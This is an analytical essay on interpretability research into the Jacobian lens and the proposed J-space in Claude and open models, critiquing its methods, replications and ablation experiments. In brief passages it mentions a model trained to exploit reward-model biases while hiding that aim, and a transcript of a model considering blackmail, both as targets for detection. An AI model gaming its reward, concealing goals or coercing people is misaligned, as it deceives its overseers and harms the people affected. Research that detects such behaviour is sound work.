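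Steering can move one direction while holding another fixed. But if the two always move together on real prompts, separating them puts the model in a state it never otherwise enters, and its response may depend on something like the dormant coordinate in the patching example. Zhao and colleagues were able to start with real requests on which harmfulness and refusal already diverged. Without such cases, a researcher can describe the two directions but has little basis for saying that they are distinct in the model.

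## Does the Jacobian lens read more than the logit lens?

Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space using the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. If the J-lens returned only what the logit lens returns, any claim about the J-space would rest on a relabeled measure. The two lenses are easy to compare because both turn an activation into a ranking of every token in the model's vocabulary.

### Deriving the lens

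A small change to the residual stream at layer l and position t passes through the remaining layers and shifts the final vector at that position and every later one. The shift is proportional to the change, and a table of derivatives called the Jacobian gives the proportions. The entry in row i and column j is the change in component i of the final vector per unit change in component j of the layer-l vector. For the largest GPT-2, the table is 1,600 by 1,600.

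The Jacobian differs from prompt to prompt. Gurnee and colleagues therefore average it over positions and over a thousand prompts of 128 tokens each, drawn from text that resembles pretraining data:

Jₗ = average over prompts, t and t′ ≥ t of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂hₗ,t

J-lens(hₗ) = softmax(W_U · norm(Jₗhₗ))

Here "norm" is the model's usual rescaling step. Each row of W_U · Jₗ is the J-lens vector for one token.

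Averaging over prompts can keep the lens from returning a word that later layers compute on only a few of them. Suppose the stream has only two numbers, one for "Mars" and one for "red", and the activation is (1, 0), so it holds only Mars. On a prompt about the planet's colour, later layers turn Mars into red. Raising the first number by 1 might then raise the final "Mars" by 1 and the final "red" by 3, and a lens built from this prompt alone would return "red". But if later layers do this on only one prompt in a hundred and just carry Mars forward on the rest, the average effect on "red" is 0.03, while the effect on "Mars" is still 1. The averaged lens therefore returns "Mars", which is what the activation holds.

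An identity matrix leaves every vector unchanged, so putting one in place of Jₗ gives back the logit lens. We can see what this leaves out by differentiating the final vector, which is hₗ plus everything the later layers add:

∂h_final,t / ∂hₗ,t = I + ∂(later additions at t) / ∂hₗ,t

The logit lens keeps I and drops the other term. It also drops every effect on later positions, which a nudge can reach only through attention. A 128-token sequence has 8,256 pairs of a position with itself or a later one, and only 128 of these (1.6 percent) pair a position with itself. Individual effects on distant tokens are probably small, so later positions may contribute less to the average than their share of the pairs suggests.

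Researchers had used Jacobians in interpretability before the J-lens. Gurnee and colleagues credit Hernandez and colleagues with using them to map subjects to objects for a single relation, such as "Miles Davis" to "trumpet". The J-lens applies the same approximation to everything the model might output.

### Why the tuned lens skips to the answer

The tuned lens also puts a matrix between the activation and the unembedding, but obtains it by training:

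tuned lens(hₗ) = softmax(W_U · LayerNorm(Aₗhₗ + bₗ))

According to the software documentation, *Tuned Lens*, training adjusts Aₗ and bₗ to minimise the KL divergence between the lens's prediction and the model's final output. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Belrose and colleagues tested the tuned lens on models with up to 20 billion parameters and found it more predictive and more reliable than the logit lens.

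Predicting the output is the wrong goal for a lens meant to show the steps that lead to it. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 is asked about the colour of a planet that the prompt does not name, the J-lens shows "color", then "Mars", then "red" at increasing depth. The tuned lens shows "red" from 38% of the model's depth onwards. Gurnee and colleagues explain that early activations already indicate what type of word is coming, and the tuned lens then returns the most likely word of that type. "Mars" appears in some of the tuned lens's word lists, but lower down.

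Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, gives a similar explanation in his part of Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues' *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a set of reviews that Anthropic invited. A fitted map predicts what the final layer will contain given an activation, so it absorbs whatever the later layers usually compute. A derivative captures only what the model would become more likely to say if that activation held slightly more of a concept.

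The tuned lens can also predict better than the logit lens without reading more from the activation. In the first third of Sonnet 4.5, the two lenses' vectors have a cosine similarity of about 0.9. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the tuned lens's constant bₗ, the difference between the two readouts almost vanished. At these depths, the tuned lens's advantage therefore comes from a term that doesn't depend on the activation.

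### Six sets of prompts with a known hidden step

Gurnee and colleagues scored the lenses on six sets of prompts they wrote. Each prompt requires an intermediate concept that is neither in the prompt nor the model's next word. *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* (2026), a blog post on a later lens, gives examples from similar sets. The intermediate concept is "restaurant" after the misspelling "resturant", and "fame" after a passage about a woman who can't buy groceries without strangers whispering and pointing.

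For each prompt, they chose one position and looked for the intermediate in the lens's ranking at every layer. Pass@k is the share of intermediates that reach the top k at any layer. The overall score is the area under the curve of pass@k against log k, scaled so that a lens scores 1 if it always ranks the intermediate first. If k runs up to 100, an intermediate contributes 1 if its best rank is 1, 0.5 if its best rank is 10, and 0 if its best rank is 100.

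The J-lens scored highest on all six sets. Its margin over the logit lens was modest on multihop questions and association (the set with passages like the one about fame), but substantial on multilingual prompts, order of operations, poetry and typos. The tuned lens came last and recovered almost nothing on association and poetry. In those two sets, the lens is applied at a full stop or a line break, where the next token carries little information.

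The score counts a hit at any layer, so it doesn't reflect how early a lens reads a concept. A logit lens that ranks "Mars" first only at layer 70 scores the same as a J-lens that ranks it first from layer 40. So on multihop questions the two lenses recover nearly the same concepts somewhere in the network, even if one does so at a much earlier layer.

Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether the model uses each lens's directions. On the multihop tasks, ablating the J-lens vector for the intermediate changed the model's output about twice as much (by KL divergence) as ablating the logit-lens or tuned-lens vector. In Claude models of three sizes, using J-lens vectors to swap one intermediate for another also changed the top answer to the one implied by the new intermediate substantially more often.

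A moderately better estimate of the same direction could account for all of the doubling in effect. Suppose the model stores the intermediate along a direction u, a lens vector has a cosine of c with u, and the rest of the vector is noise that doesn't affect the output. Ablating the lens vector then removes a share c² of the intermediate. For small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the change, so the measured effect is proportional to c⁴. A vector with a cosine of 0.6 would therefore have (0.6/0.5)⁴, or 2.07, times the effect of one with a cosine of 0.5.

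Through most of the network, the J-lens's readout matches the model's actual next-token distribution less closely than those of the other two lenses, including the logit lens. Gurnee and colleagues call this "a feature rather than a defect", since they did not design the lens to predict the next token. That is reasonable, but it means that any claim that one lens is more accurate than another must name the task.

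### Agreement by depth

The lenses diverge in some parts of the network and not in others. In Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues distinguish four ranges.

| Depth | Agreement between J-lens and logit lens | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 0–33 | Vectors nearly orthogonal, top tokens almost never match | Neither is readable |
| About 38–58 | Cosine climbs from near 0 to about 0.7, top tokens seldom match | J-lens begins to show intermediates, logit lens mostly does not |
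| About 62–92 | Readouts converge steadily | Both show intermediates |
| Last few layers | Almost complete | Both show the next token |

Individual prompts follow this pattern. On the Mars question, both lenses show "Mars" and then "red" at the same upper layers, but below layer 58 the logit lens shows fragments such as "vah" and "valea". When the model silently computes 3² − 2, both lenses show "nine" and then "seven", but only the J-lens shows "arithmetic" and "math" at lower layers. On a multilingual prompt, the J-lens shows "Chinese" one layer earlier than the logit lens.

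The contrast was starker on two prompts, one containing the amino-acid sequence of a fluorescent protein and the other a face drawn in text characters. The J-lens gave a coherent series of concepts for both, while the logit lens gave mostly noise throughout. These prompts are the best candidates for content that the logit lens misses altogether, but Gurnee and colleagues picked their examples to illustrate how the other lenses fail.

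The Jacobian lens paper describes the logit lens as "quite useful in practice" and says it captures much of the structure that the Jacobian lens identifies, though somewhat less reliably, particularly in earlier layers.

### How much of the gain comes from later tokens?

Unlike the logit lens, the J-lens corrects for changes of coordinates between layers and counts effects on later tokens. Gurnee and colleagues present it mainly as a correction for coordinate changes, but Nanda attributes most of the measured gain to counting effects on later tokens.

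He uses the sentence "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". When a model processes "Jordan", it retrieves facts about the man, including basketball, before it reaches "plays the sport of". "Basketball" is unlikely to be the next word at that point but likely to appear soon afterwards, so a lens that scores only the next word will probably not rank it highly.

Gurnee and colleagues tested variants of the recipe that restrict the average to the current position, restrict it to later positions, or hold attention patterns fixed while computing the derivatives. Nanda reads the results as showing that versions restricted to a single token only mildly outperform the logit lens, and that allowing later tokens explains the rest of the Jacobian lens's advantage. Gurnee and colleagues themselves describe the recipes they tested as fairly consistent with one another. Nanda also reports that, according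 to Gurnee and colleagues, even the single-token version looks better than the logit lens in earlier layers. This would hardly affect the pass@k score, because most intermediates are still readable at later layers, where the logit lens works well.

A finding in Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026) fits Nanda's view. They moved the outputs of single neurons to other layers and found that the outputs keep roughly the same meaning across most layers. If coordinates change that little between layers, correcting for the change can't help much. But neuron outputs are only part of the residual stream, and Shone and Dunlap interpret them with the J-lens, so their result is not an independent check on the J-lens.

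If Nanda is right, the J-lens targets what the model may say at any point from here on, not just the next word. That alone doesn't mean it reads different content from the logit lens. A single direction for "basketball" may sometimes affect the next word and often affect later ones, and a lens that uses both effects can estimate that direction with less noise. A concept that affected only later words, at every depth, would be different content, because a lens aimed at the next word could never find it. Researchers could look for such concepts by comparing the version of the J-lens restricted to later positions with the version restricted to the current one.

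### Tests on open models

Nanda's team repeated the readout tests on Qwen 3.6 27B, an openly available model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They computed the Jacobians from 25 prompts, skipped the first four tokens of each because the activation vectors there were unusually long, and wrote new test questions that this weaker model could handle. For comparison, they used the logit lens, the Chinese word for the intermediate, and the final answer.

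The results were mixed:

- **Multilingual prompts and typos** replicated.
- **Association** had poor scores, but the team counts it as a success because the test accepted only one word per passage and related words ranked much higher than others.
- **Multihop questions** seemed to show a weak effect until the team compared it with the effect of swapping the answer, which was larger throughout.
- **Poetry and arithmetic** failed. Nanda suggests that experimenter error or the model's weaker abilities may be to blame.

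The multihop test needs a control that swaps the answer instead of the intermediate step. Suppose the question asks for the capital of the country that makes champagne, and a swap replaces "France" with another country. If the vectors for "France" and "Paris" have a cosine of 0.5, subtracting "France" also subtracts half as much of "Paris". The answer could then change even if the model never used France as a step. In Claude's middle layers, swapping the intermediate worked much better than swapping the answer, which is hard to explain by this overlap. On Qwen, swapping the intermediate did not have this advantage, and Nanda thinks the facts in the test were too easy and too closely related.

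He has a similar doubt about multilingual prompts, where the J-lens on Claude tends to show English words. If English tokens have longer vectors because they are more common, their inflated scores will tend to put them near the top of any list. Ranking tokens by cosine similarity would remove this effect.

Two tests on smaller models gave conflicting results. *The Jacobian lens* (2026), a chapter of an online tutorial, ran the six prompt sets on Qwen3.5-0.8B. The J-lens scored higher than the logit lens on all six, with 0.781 against 0.432 on typos. On a French sentence about the season after summer, the J-lens ranked "season" and "summer" first or second around layer 16, where the logit lens ranked them 999th or lower.

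*J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* (2026) found the opposite. The logit lens did better at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. In GPT-2 small, the J-lens ranked the correct answer 11,184th at the first layer tested, and the rank reached single digits only at the last. Fitting the lens on 150 sequences instead of 30 made almost no difference. The J-lens also predicts the next token badly on Claude, so a poor rank for the model's immediate answer is unsurprising, but the post reports that the J-lens also lost on the task where the theory behind it predicts an advantage. Model size can hardly be the whole explanation, since the Qwen model is small too.

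### The R-lens and the J++ lens

In the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers, the J-lens is nearly as unreadable as the logit lens. Gurnee and colleagues leave open whether those layers hold nothing the model could put into words or hold such content but the lens fails to read it. *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* argues for the second explanation. Computing the J-lens for an early layer requires carrying derivatives back through nearly the whole network, and errors accumulate on the way.

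The R-lens changes only this backward calculation. It treats two quantities as constants, the length that each normalisation step divides by and the factor σ(x), between 0 and 1, by which the activation function SiLU multiplies its input x. The full derivative of SiLU is σ(x) + xσ′(x), and the R-lens keeps only σ(x). When x is −1.28, the two terms cancel and the full derivative is about 0, although the unit passes on 22 percent of its input. If a unit outputs a × b, crediting each factor with its derivative times its value gives a total of 2ab, twice the output, so the R-lens also halves the credit for each factor.

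*J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* points out that none of this changes what the model computes. The collection provides matched pairs of the two lenses for eight open models, each fitted on the same 25 prompts, so any difference between the readings in a pair comes from the backward calculation alone.

The post scores the lenses by the share of intermediates in the top ten, averaged over layers, so early reading counts for more than it did in the tests on Claude. The R-lens had no advantage on the smallest models. It did better on all the others, and its lead grew with size. The largest lead was on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters. Some of the individual differences are large:

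| Token | Concept | R-lens | J-lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Jordan" | basketball | layer 4 | layer 20 |
| "sushi" | Japan | layer 2 | layer 14 |
| "aganst" | against | layer 4 | never |
| "Verona" | Italy | around layer 5 | ranked below 1,000th |

The post concludes that the early layers clearly contain the kind of content the J-lens is meant to find. The "sushi" and "Verona" results may have a simpler explanation, because a word's own vector already carries associations, as the earlier test on place names showed. "Japan" at layer 2 may be part of what the model stores with the word "sushi" rather than a step in working out a capital city. Running the R-lens on the word vectors before any layer has processed them would help distinguish these possibilities.

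An ablation test on 30 multihop questions partly answers this. On nearly all the models, removing the R-lens direction for the intermediate from only the first half of the layers reduced accuracy more than removing the J-lens or logit-lens direction. So the early directions do affect the answer. But the researchers removed them at the second-to-last token of the prompt, which in the sushi question is not "sushi".

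In October 2026, Ayonrinde and Lindsey announced the J++ lens in *Circuits Updates*, Anthropic's series of informal research notes. They had found that some positions contribute very noisy derivatives to the J-lens average. Their version sorts the activations at each layer into clusters, computes a Jacobian for each cluster, and combines the Jacobians using learned weights, which mostly discard the clusters that give poor readings. It also uses the R-lens's backward calculation and filters out spurious tokens. They report that it reveals intermediates more reliably than the J-lens or the R-lens.

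The filter complicates comparisons because deleting junk tokens from a ranking moves up the tokens below them, which can improve a top-ten score even if the directions stay the same. A fair test would apply the same filter to the logit lens.

With so many variants, a shared test would be more informative than each team's own prompts, and WorkspaceBench aims to provide one. *The logit lens zoo* (mischief, 2026), a guide to the whole family published in late November, describes WorkspaceBench as a benchmark for lenses that read a model's "global workspace" and recommends the benchmark's account of what such a lens should be able to do.

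### Less noise or different content?

All these lenses draw their output from the same list of tokens, so the J-lens can't output anything the logit lens couldn't, and both are limited to concepts that fit in one token. On a transcript in which a model considers blackmail, the J-lens shows "black" and "ext". To get "blackmail", Gurnee and colleagues had to build a different tool, the template lens. For each of about 12,700 common words, this lens averages the model's activations at the end of passages that lead up to the word, then adjusts the averages to bring out what distinguishes each word from the rest.

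The template lens uses no derivatives, yet on single-token concepts it reads and swaps intermediates about as well as the J-lens. Two such different procedures are unlikely to agree by accident, so their agreement is convergent validity in Campbell and Fiske's sense. It also suggests that the Jacobian is one good way to estimate these directions rather than part of what defines them.

A better estimate of the same directions would also produce most of the J-lens's other advantages. The logit lens usually shows the same intermediates some layers later, and a moderate gain in accuracy would be enough to explain the stronger ablation effect. The R-lens has since improved on the J-lens roughly as the J-lens improved on the logit lens, showing "basketball" at layer 4 instead of layer 20. It does this simply by changing how a program computes derivatives, so reading a concept at an earlier layer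 is not enough to establish new content.

The J-lens is best described as a better measure of what the logit lens already measures, at least where the logit lens eventually reads the same concepts. It is more than a relabeled logit lens because, on Claude, it recovers more intermediates and gives more effective directions for changing them. The protein and face prompts remain exceptions. Deciding whether they involve different content would require showing that the logit lens fails on them for some reason other than noise.

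Spearman's correction would help if researchers applied it layer by layer and used reworded prompts to estimate each lens's reliability. Fitting the J-lens twice on different text would not be enough, because errors in the backward calculation would recur in both fits and the choice of text adds little noise, since ten prompts already give a lens that outperforms both competing methods on Claude. Around layer 50, where the top tokens seldom match, a corrected correlation near 1 would mean that the logit lens gives the same information with more noise. A correlation well below 1 would be the first good evidence that the two lenses measure different things.

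## Is the J-space a distinct structure?

Gurnee and colleagues claim that a small part of each activation, built from directions tied to words, holds the concepts that Claude can report and reason with, while the much larger remainder handles routine processing. This claim could be false even if the J-lens is the best way to find the words an activation favours, because those words might play no particular role in how the model works.

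### What belongs to the J-space

The vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so the J-lens vectors usually span the whole stream. Any activation is then some combination of them, and "the space they span" would single out nothing. Gurnee and colleagues therefore restrict the combinations. A point belongs to the J-space only if it is a sum of at most k J-lens vectors with no negative coefficients:

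x = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₖvₖ, with every aᵢ ≥ 0

Suppose activations had two dimensions, there were three J-lens vectors, and k were 1. The J-space would be three rays from the origin, and most of the plane would lie outside it. An activation's J-space component would be the nearest point on any of the rays, and the remainder would be the activation minus that point. A real model has too many combinations of vectors to check, so a search procedure picks the vectors step by step.

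The researchers call k, the number of vectors, "somewhat arbitrary" and usually keep it at or below 25. At about 25 vectors, adding another typically improves the fit no more than adding a random direction would. They use 16 vectors to split concepts, 25 to split probes and 10 in their broad ablation, so the J-space differs slightly in extent between experiments.

Others have already used the name "J-space" for different things. *Measuring Mechanistic Uncertainty in Large Language Models via Causal Robustness* (2026) calls it a subspace, although a reader of the LessWrong post *a global workspace in language models* pointed out that it is not a vector space. Ablating the "subspace" spanned by all the J-lens vectors would usually delete the entire activation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, applies the name to the range of layers where the J-lens works best. These different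 uses could lead to the jingle fallacy, which is assuming that things are the same because they share a name.

In every layer, the J-space explains at most 10 percent of the variance in activations beyond what random directions explain. The comparison is needed because a large dictionary can fit any vector to some extent. In a model the size of the largest GPT-2, the best 16 of 50,257 random directions would explain roughly 12 percent of the variance of an arbitrary vector. This share falls as the number of dimensions grows.

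Gurnee and colleagues also propose a distance between the J-space and any rival space. If d_F(x) is the distance from an activation x to the nearest point of space F, then

distance(F, G) = √(average of (d_F(x) − d_G(x))²)

The distance from an activation to the nearest point in a space could in principle show whether the J-space differs from a space built from logit-lens vectors, but it barely distinguishes small spaces from each other. A space that captures 10 percent of an activation's variance leaves a distance of √0.9, or about 0.95, of the activation's length, compared with 1 for a space that captures nothing. By this measure, the J-space would be close to an empty space, so interventions are more informative.

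### Splitting a concept in two

Gurnee and colleagues compared the J-space component of a concept's vector with the remainder in two settings. For verbal report, they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. To get a vector for each concept without using the J-lens, they recorded the activation just before Claude replied to "Tell me about" the concept and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. The J-space component accounted for a median of only 6 to 7 percent of the vector's variance. They then used either the J-space component or the remainder to swap Claude's chosen item for another, and counted how often the new item reached the top five outputs.

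To test reasoning, they asked questions with an unspoken intermediate step, such as how many legs the animal that spins webs has. They averaged activations over prompts that imply the same intermediate through different clues, then subtracted the average over all intermediates. Here the J-space component held about 10 to 15 percent of the variance. A swap succeeded if the answer implied by the new intermediate became Claude's top answer.

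| Swapped part | Verbal report | Two-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors themselves | 88% | 60% |
| J-space component | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, J-space clamped | 0% | 6% |

When clamping keeps the remainder from writing the new concept into the J-space, most of the remainder's effect on reasoning disappears. The remainder therefore seems to hold the concept in a form that later layers convert into J-space content before using it.

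The verbal-report figures need careful interpretation because the researchers rescaled every perturbation to the same size. A component with 6.5 percent of the variance has about 0.25 of the concept vector's length, while the remainder has 0.97, so the rescaling boosts the J-space component almost fourfold relative to the remainder. The swap rates therefore compare the two parts per unit of length rather than at their original sizes. The clamping result is less open to this doubt, because the remainder keeps its full strength and still has no effect.

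### How much of the result is built in?

J-lens vectors are the directions that, on average, make Claude more likely to say a given word. It is therefore unsurprising that swapping them changes which word Claude says, and Gurnee and colleagues concede that some link of this kind follows from how the vectors are constructed.

The split has the same problem. Suppose a push p changes the log-odds of saying "rugby" by g·p, with g = (1, 0), and the concept vector for rugby is (0.25, 0.97). The part along g produces the entire effect, and the remainder, with 94 percent of the variance, produces none. The part along g would produce the entire effect in any model and for any concept vector. Likewise, if an employer builds a test only from questions that good and bad workers answered differently, the discarded questions will predict performance poorly.

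The real experiment is less exact than this example because the J-lens averages over a thousand unrelated prompts and the J-space component mixes vectors for up to 16 words. The direction of the gap between 59 and 5 percent was still predictable, though its size was not guaranteed.

Results further from the J-lens's definition are stronger evidence of a distinct structure. In one experiment, the researchers told Claude that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations, and injected a J-lens vector, such as the one for "lightning", while it read the user's message. Claude reported the injected concept in most trials, but did not say the word earlier in its reply. The J-lens counts effects on later words, but *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) finds that the derivatives behind it are concentrated on a position's effect on itself and on a few particular positions. An effect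 that appears only when Claude answers the relevant question is therefore probably a small part of what defines the vector.

In another experiment, Claude read a sentence that implied a concept, such as France by way of croissants and the Louvre, and then had to name either the country or a country the sentence did *not* describe. Across 63 such items, ablating the implied concept's vector late in the network (75 to 92 percent of the way through) made Claude less likely to say the word under either instruction. Ablating it earlier, at 38 to 54 percent, left naming almost unchanged but made Claude about five times as likely to say the word it was supposed to avoid, which is the opposite of what the definition suggests. An equally large push against another concept from the same category had a significantly smaller effect.

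A direction defined by its tendency to promote "France" was helping Claude not to say "France", which the construction of the lens can't explain. The result also complicates the idea of a single J-space, since the vectors for one word have different effects at different depths.

### The comparison that is missing

The split shows that the J-space component does more than the remainder. Showing that the *J-space* is the privileged part would require repeating the split with other dictionaries, such as logit-lens vectors, sparse autoencoder features or an equally large random set. Gurnee and colleagues do not report doing so with any of these.

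A random dictionary would show how well any sparse approximation of a concept can do. If sparse autoencoder features did as well as J-lens vectors, being sparse and meaningful would matter more than being tied to a word. The logit-lens version is the most important test of whether the J-space is a relabeled measure. Suppose verbal-report swaps succeeded 50 percent of the time with the logit-lens component and 8 percent with the remainder. Claude would still have a privileged, word-like part, but the logit lens, an older measure, would have located it, and the J-space would be a sharper estimate of the same thing.

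The published controls do not quite fill the gap. Swapping whole logit-lens vectors redirected answers less often than swapping J-lens vectors, but the researchers did not use logit-lens vectors to split a concept. They also ablated the J-space while Claude described its stream of consciousness, and compared this with perturbations of equal size, some of which came from dictionaries of sparse autoencoder features or of Claude's own activations. The J-space ablation sharply reduced experiential language, while the main matched controls left it near its usual level. This result is well controlled, but it concerns a style of writing. The same dictionaries could be used in the reasoning test.

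The reasoning result also has a precedent. Gurnee and colleagues cite earlier work by Li and others, who used the logit lens to read the intermediate entity in a two-step question from the middle layers, then redirected the model's answer by patching along the directions they had decoded. The idea that word-related directions carry intermediate steps therefore predates the J-space.

Davide and Collovà (2026), in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, compared J-lens and logit-lens directions in the open model Minerva-7B. They chose 25 cases in which the model had accepted a falsehood even though the J-lens could find the true answer inside it. Ablating the false word's J-lens direction restored the true answer in 13 cases, and ablating its logit-lens direction did so in 12. Human annotators later put the J-lens figure at 11. Ablating a random direction or an unrelated word's direction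 never restored the true answer.

The choice of direction clearly mattered, but the Jacobian correction made no detectable difference. However, the test was lenient on the logit lens because it covered layers 19 to 29 of 32, and at similar depths in Claude the two lenses largely converge. A stricter test would intervene between about 38 and 58 percent of the depth, where they differ most.

One comparison on Claude favours the J-lens more clearly. In a model trained to exploit biases in its reward model while hiding this aim, "reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 J-lens words even on unrelated questions. The logit lens showed neither word at the same positions. This shows that the two lenses give different readings, but it doesn't establish which directions the model uses.

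### Does a swapped concept carry the answer with it?

When Claude is asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, replacing the vector for "spider" with the one for "ant" changes its answer from 8 to 6. Perhaps the "spider" vector also partly encodes "8" and the "ant" vector "6", so the swap inserts the new answer directly.

Gurnee and colleagues reply by comparing the depths at which the two swaps begin to succeed. If the intermediate swap worked only through this overlap, it would be a weaker version of swapping "8" for "6" directly, and both should begin to succeed at the same depth. In Sonnet 4.5, the intermediate swap took effect a median of about 17 percent earlier than the direct swap.

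This advantage has been less clear in open models. On Qwen 3.6 27B, Nanda's team found that swapping the answer had a larger effect throughout. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) ablated J-lens directions in a Qwen model and in Ouro and Huginn, two models that pass activations through the same layers repeatedly. The figures show how many previously correct answers stayed correct after ablation.

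| Direction removed | Qwen | Ouro | Huginn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated word | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Concept in the prompt | 72% | 71% | 61% |
| Answer | 53% | 19% | 0% |

The concept's direction matters in all three models, since removing an unrelated direction has no effect. It is not surprising that the answer's direction matters more, because every way of computing the answer ends in that direction, while a model can recover a removed concept from the prompt. However, neither study shows the early effect that, in Claude, rules out the possibility that the concept's direction already carries the answer.

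Using the same swap for several questions is another way to rule out the possibility that the swap simply inserts the answer. Gurnee and colleagues replaced "France" with "China" in prompts about the country's capital, language and continent, and Claude gave the right answer for China each time. A single inserted answer could not produce all three. Swaps were much less successful in the wider experiment, which covered 16 types of question about countries, months, animals and numbers. They worked in 76 of 192 trials: 42 of 48 for countries, 34 of 96 for months and animals combined, and none of 48 for number words. Doubling the strength of the swap raised the total to 101.

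Swaps tended to fail when the original concept's vector was only weakly active. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that Claude may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or that the vectors for number words may not capture how it represents them. Either is possible, but in both cases the experiment demonstrates flexible use mainly for countries.

Numbers did behave as the theory predicts in one example. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, Sonnet 4.5 computes 21, then 42, then 49. Replacing 21 with 63 raised the probability of 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. Replacing 42 with 63 raised the probability of 70, which is 63 + 7. The same number led to different answers depending on which intermediate result it replaced, so later layers must have operated on it. Replacing 4 or 17 had almost no effect, which suggests that the first addition happens outside the J-space.

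*Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (He and Wu, 2026) offers a systematic version of this test. Suppose a network has two modules, one storing who holds each object and the other storing where each person is. In the first run, Jeff has the football and is in the room, while Bill is in the hospital. The researchers replace the message between the modules with one from another run, in which Bill has the football and is in the kitchen. When asked where the football is, the network will answer "room" if it doesn't use the new message, "kitchen" if the message carries a finished answer, and "hospital" if the message only names Bill and the receiving module looks up his location in the first run.

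He and Wu built a small language model around a workspace, and 97 percent of the answers were of the "hospital" kind. They also trained two models that differed only in their training data. One passed on finished answers and the other looked them up, but accuracy, ablation and an ordinary swap gave the same results for both.

The spider swap cannot distinguish a smuggled answer from a looked-up one, because both are 6. If the prompt first stated that ants have ten legs, a smuggled answer would still be 6 after the swap, but a looked-up one would be 10.

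### What carries on without the J-space?

Gurnee and colleagues predict that interfering with the J-space will disrupt only reporting and flexible reasoning. If the J-space were simply where Claude stores its information, interfering with it should disrupt every task that needs that information.

The researchers gave Claude a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" over the tokens of the accompanying question. Claude then said the passage was in French, named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez as an author in the language, and gave the franc as the old currency. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish, and it still noticed when a French sentence interrupted the text. The pattern held over eight passages, even though "Spanish" appeared in the J-lens about equally often in all the tasks.

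Redundancy could also explain this result, because the swap left the Spanish passage untouched and a model can copy a text's language from any preceding word. A second experiment is less open to that explanation. Claude has to track the length of a line to know where to break it. When the researchers swapped numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties at every position, Claude reported a 46-character line as having 65 characters but broke its lines in the same place as before. Number words did not appear in the J-lens at all during ordinary line-breaking, so Claude must keep that count in some other form.

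Both are one-way dissociations. The reverse would be an intervention outside the J-space that moves the line break without changing the reported number. The researchers come closest to this with a comparison of readouts. They trained probes for properties such as verb tense and programming language, and removed each probe's J-space component. Telling Claude to imagine that some JavaScript was Python raised "python" in the J-lens but barely moved the probe, whereas real Python did move it. A past-tense sentence raised the tense probe by six standard deviations while "past" stayed far down the J-lens ranking.

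The result for imagined Python may only reflect the word "Python" in the instruction, since the researchers found elsewhere that mentioning a concept often puts it in the J-space. That does not explain the past-tense result, which shows that Claude represents a property that does not appear in the J-lens output, as one would expect if the J-space holds only some of what Claude represents.

The broadest test removed the ten most active J-lens directions at every position over a band of layers. It left in place directions for words among the ten most likely outputs, to avoid deleting the answer. At the heaviest setting, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, while scores for sentiment, grammatical acceptability, multiple-choice questions and finding answers in a text hardly changed. Performance on translation, summaries, trivia and sonnets fell well below that of the smaller Claude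 Haiku 4.5.

This list could mean that the ablation damaged flexible reasoning. It could also mean that the ablation damaged the model's ability to produce new words, since the surviving tasks let it choose or copy an answer and the others don't. The trivia results fit the second reading better, because Gurnee and colleagues elsewhere count one-step factual recall as automatic. The mathematics results fit the first, because Claude scored much better when it could write out its working than when it had to answer directly, even though writing out the working requires more words. This suggests that the ablation removed a place to keep intermediate results. Anthropic's public summary says that Claude "lost its higher-order cognitive functions", which is a stronger claim than a mixed set of scores on fourteen tasks can support.

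### Is the model wired around it?

If many parts of the network use the J-space, the weights should contain evidence of it. In the middle layers, the next feed-forward block amplifies J-lens vectors about ten times as much as random directions, but it amplifies the output directions of single neurons about as much as random ones.

Some of this is also built in, because the J-lens finds directions by their effect on everything downstream, starting with the next block. Random directions are also an easy comparison. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) passed different kinds of directions through the Jacobians of open models. Principal components, the directions along which activations vary most, came out surprisingly large compared with random ones, and on Qwen3-14B they matched the J-lens directions after the fifth.

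Connections to *earlier* layers are better evidence, because the J-lens is computed from derivatives that don't pass through those layers. Gurnee and colleagues found that neurons in the preceding layer also write along J-lens directions at well above the random level. They then matched each neuron to its closest direction in an equal mix of J-lens vectors and neighbouring neurons' weights. The closest direction was a J-lens vector for 60 to 65 percent of neurons in the middle layers, a moderate preference compared with the 50 percent expected by chance.

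The researchers also identified the 1 percent of middle-layer attention heads that best relay J-lens vectors between positions. Disabling these heads cut the rate at which Claude reported injected thoughts from 54 to 9 percent, while disabling the same number of random heads in the same layers did not reduce it. Disabling the J-lens heads changed Claude's top next-word prediction at only 5 percent of positions, compared with 2 percent for the random heads. Disabling the heads that best relay other kinds of direction, which the researchers had also identified, would be a stricter control.

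### A working memory or a "global workspace"?

Most of this evidence supports the fairly modest claim that Claude holds some intermediate results in a word-like form that later layers read and operate on. This amounts to a working memory. The claim does not depend on any theory of the brain, and it would still hold if logit-lens vectors turned out to identify the same memory less accurately.

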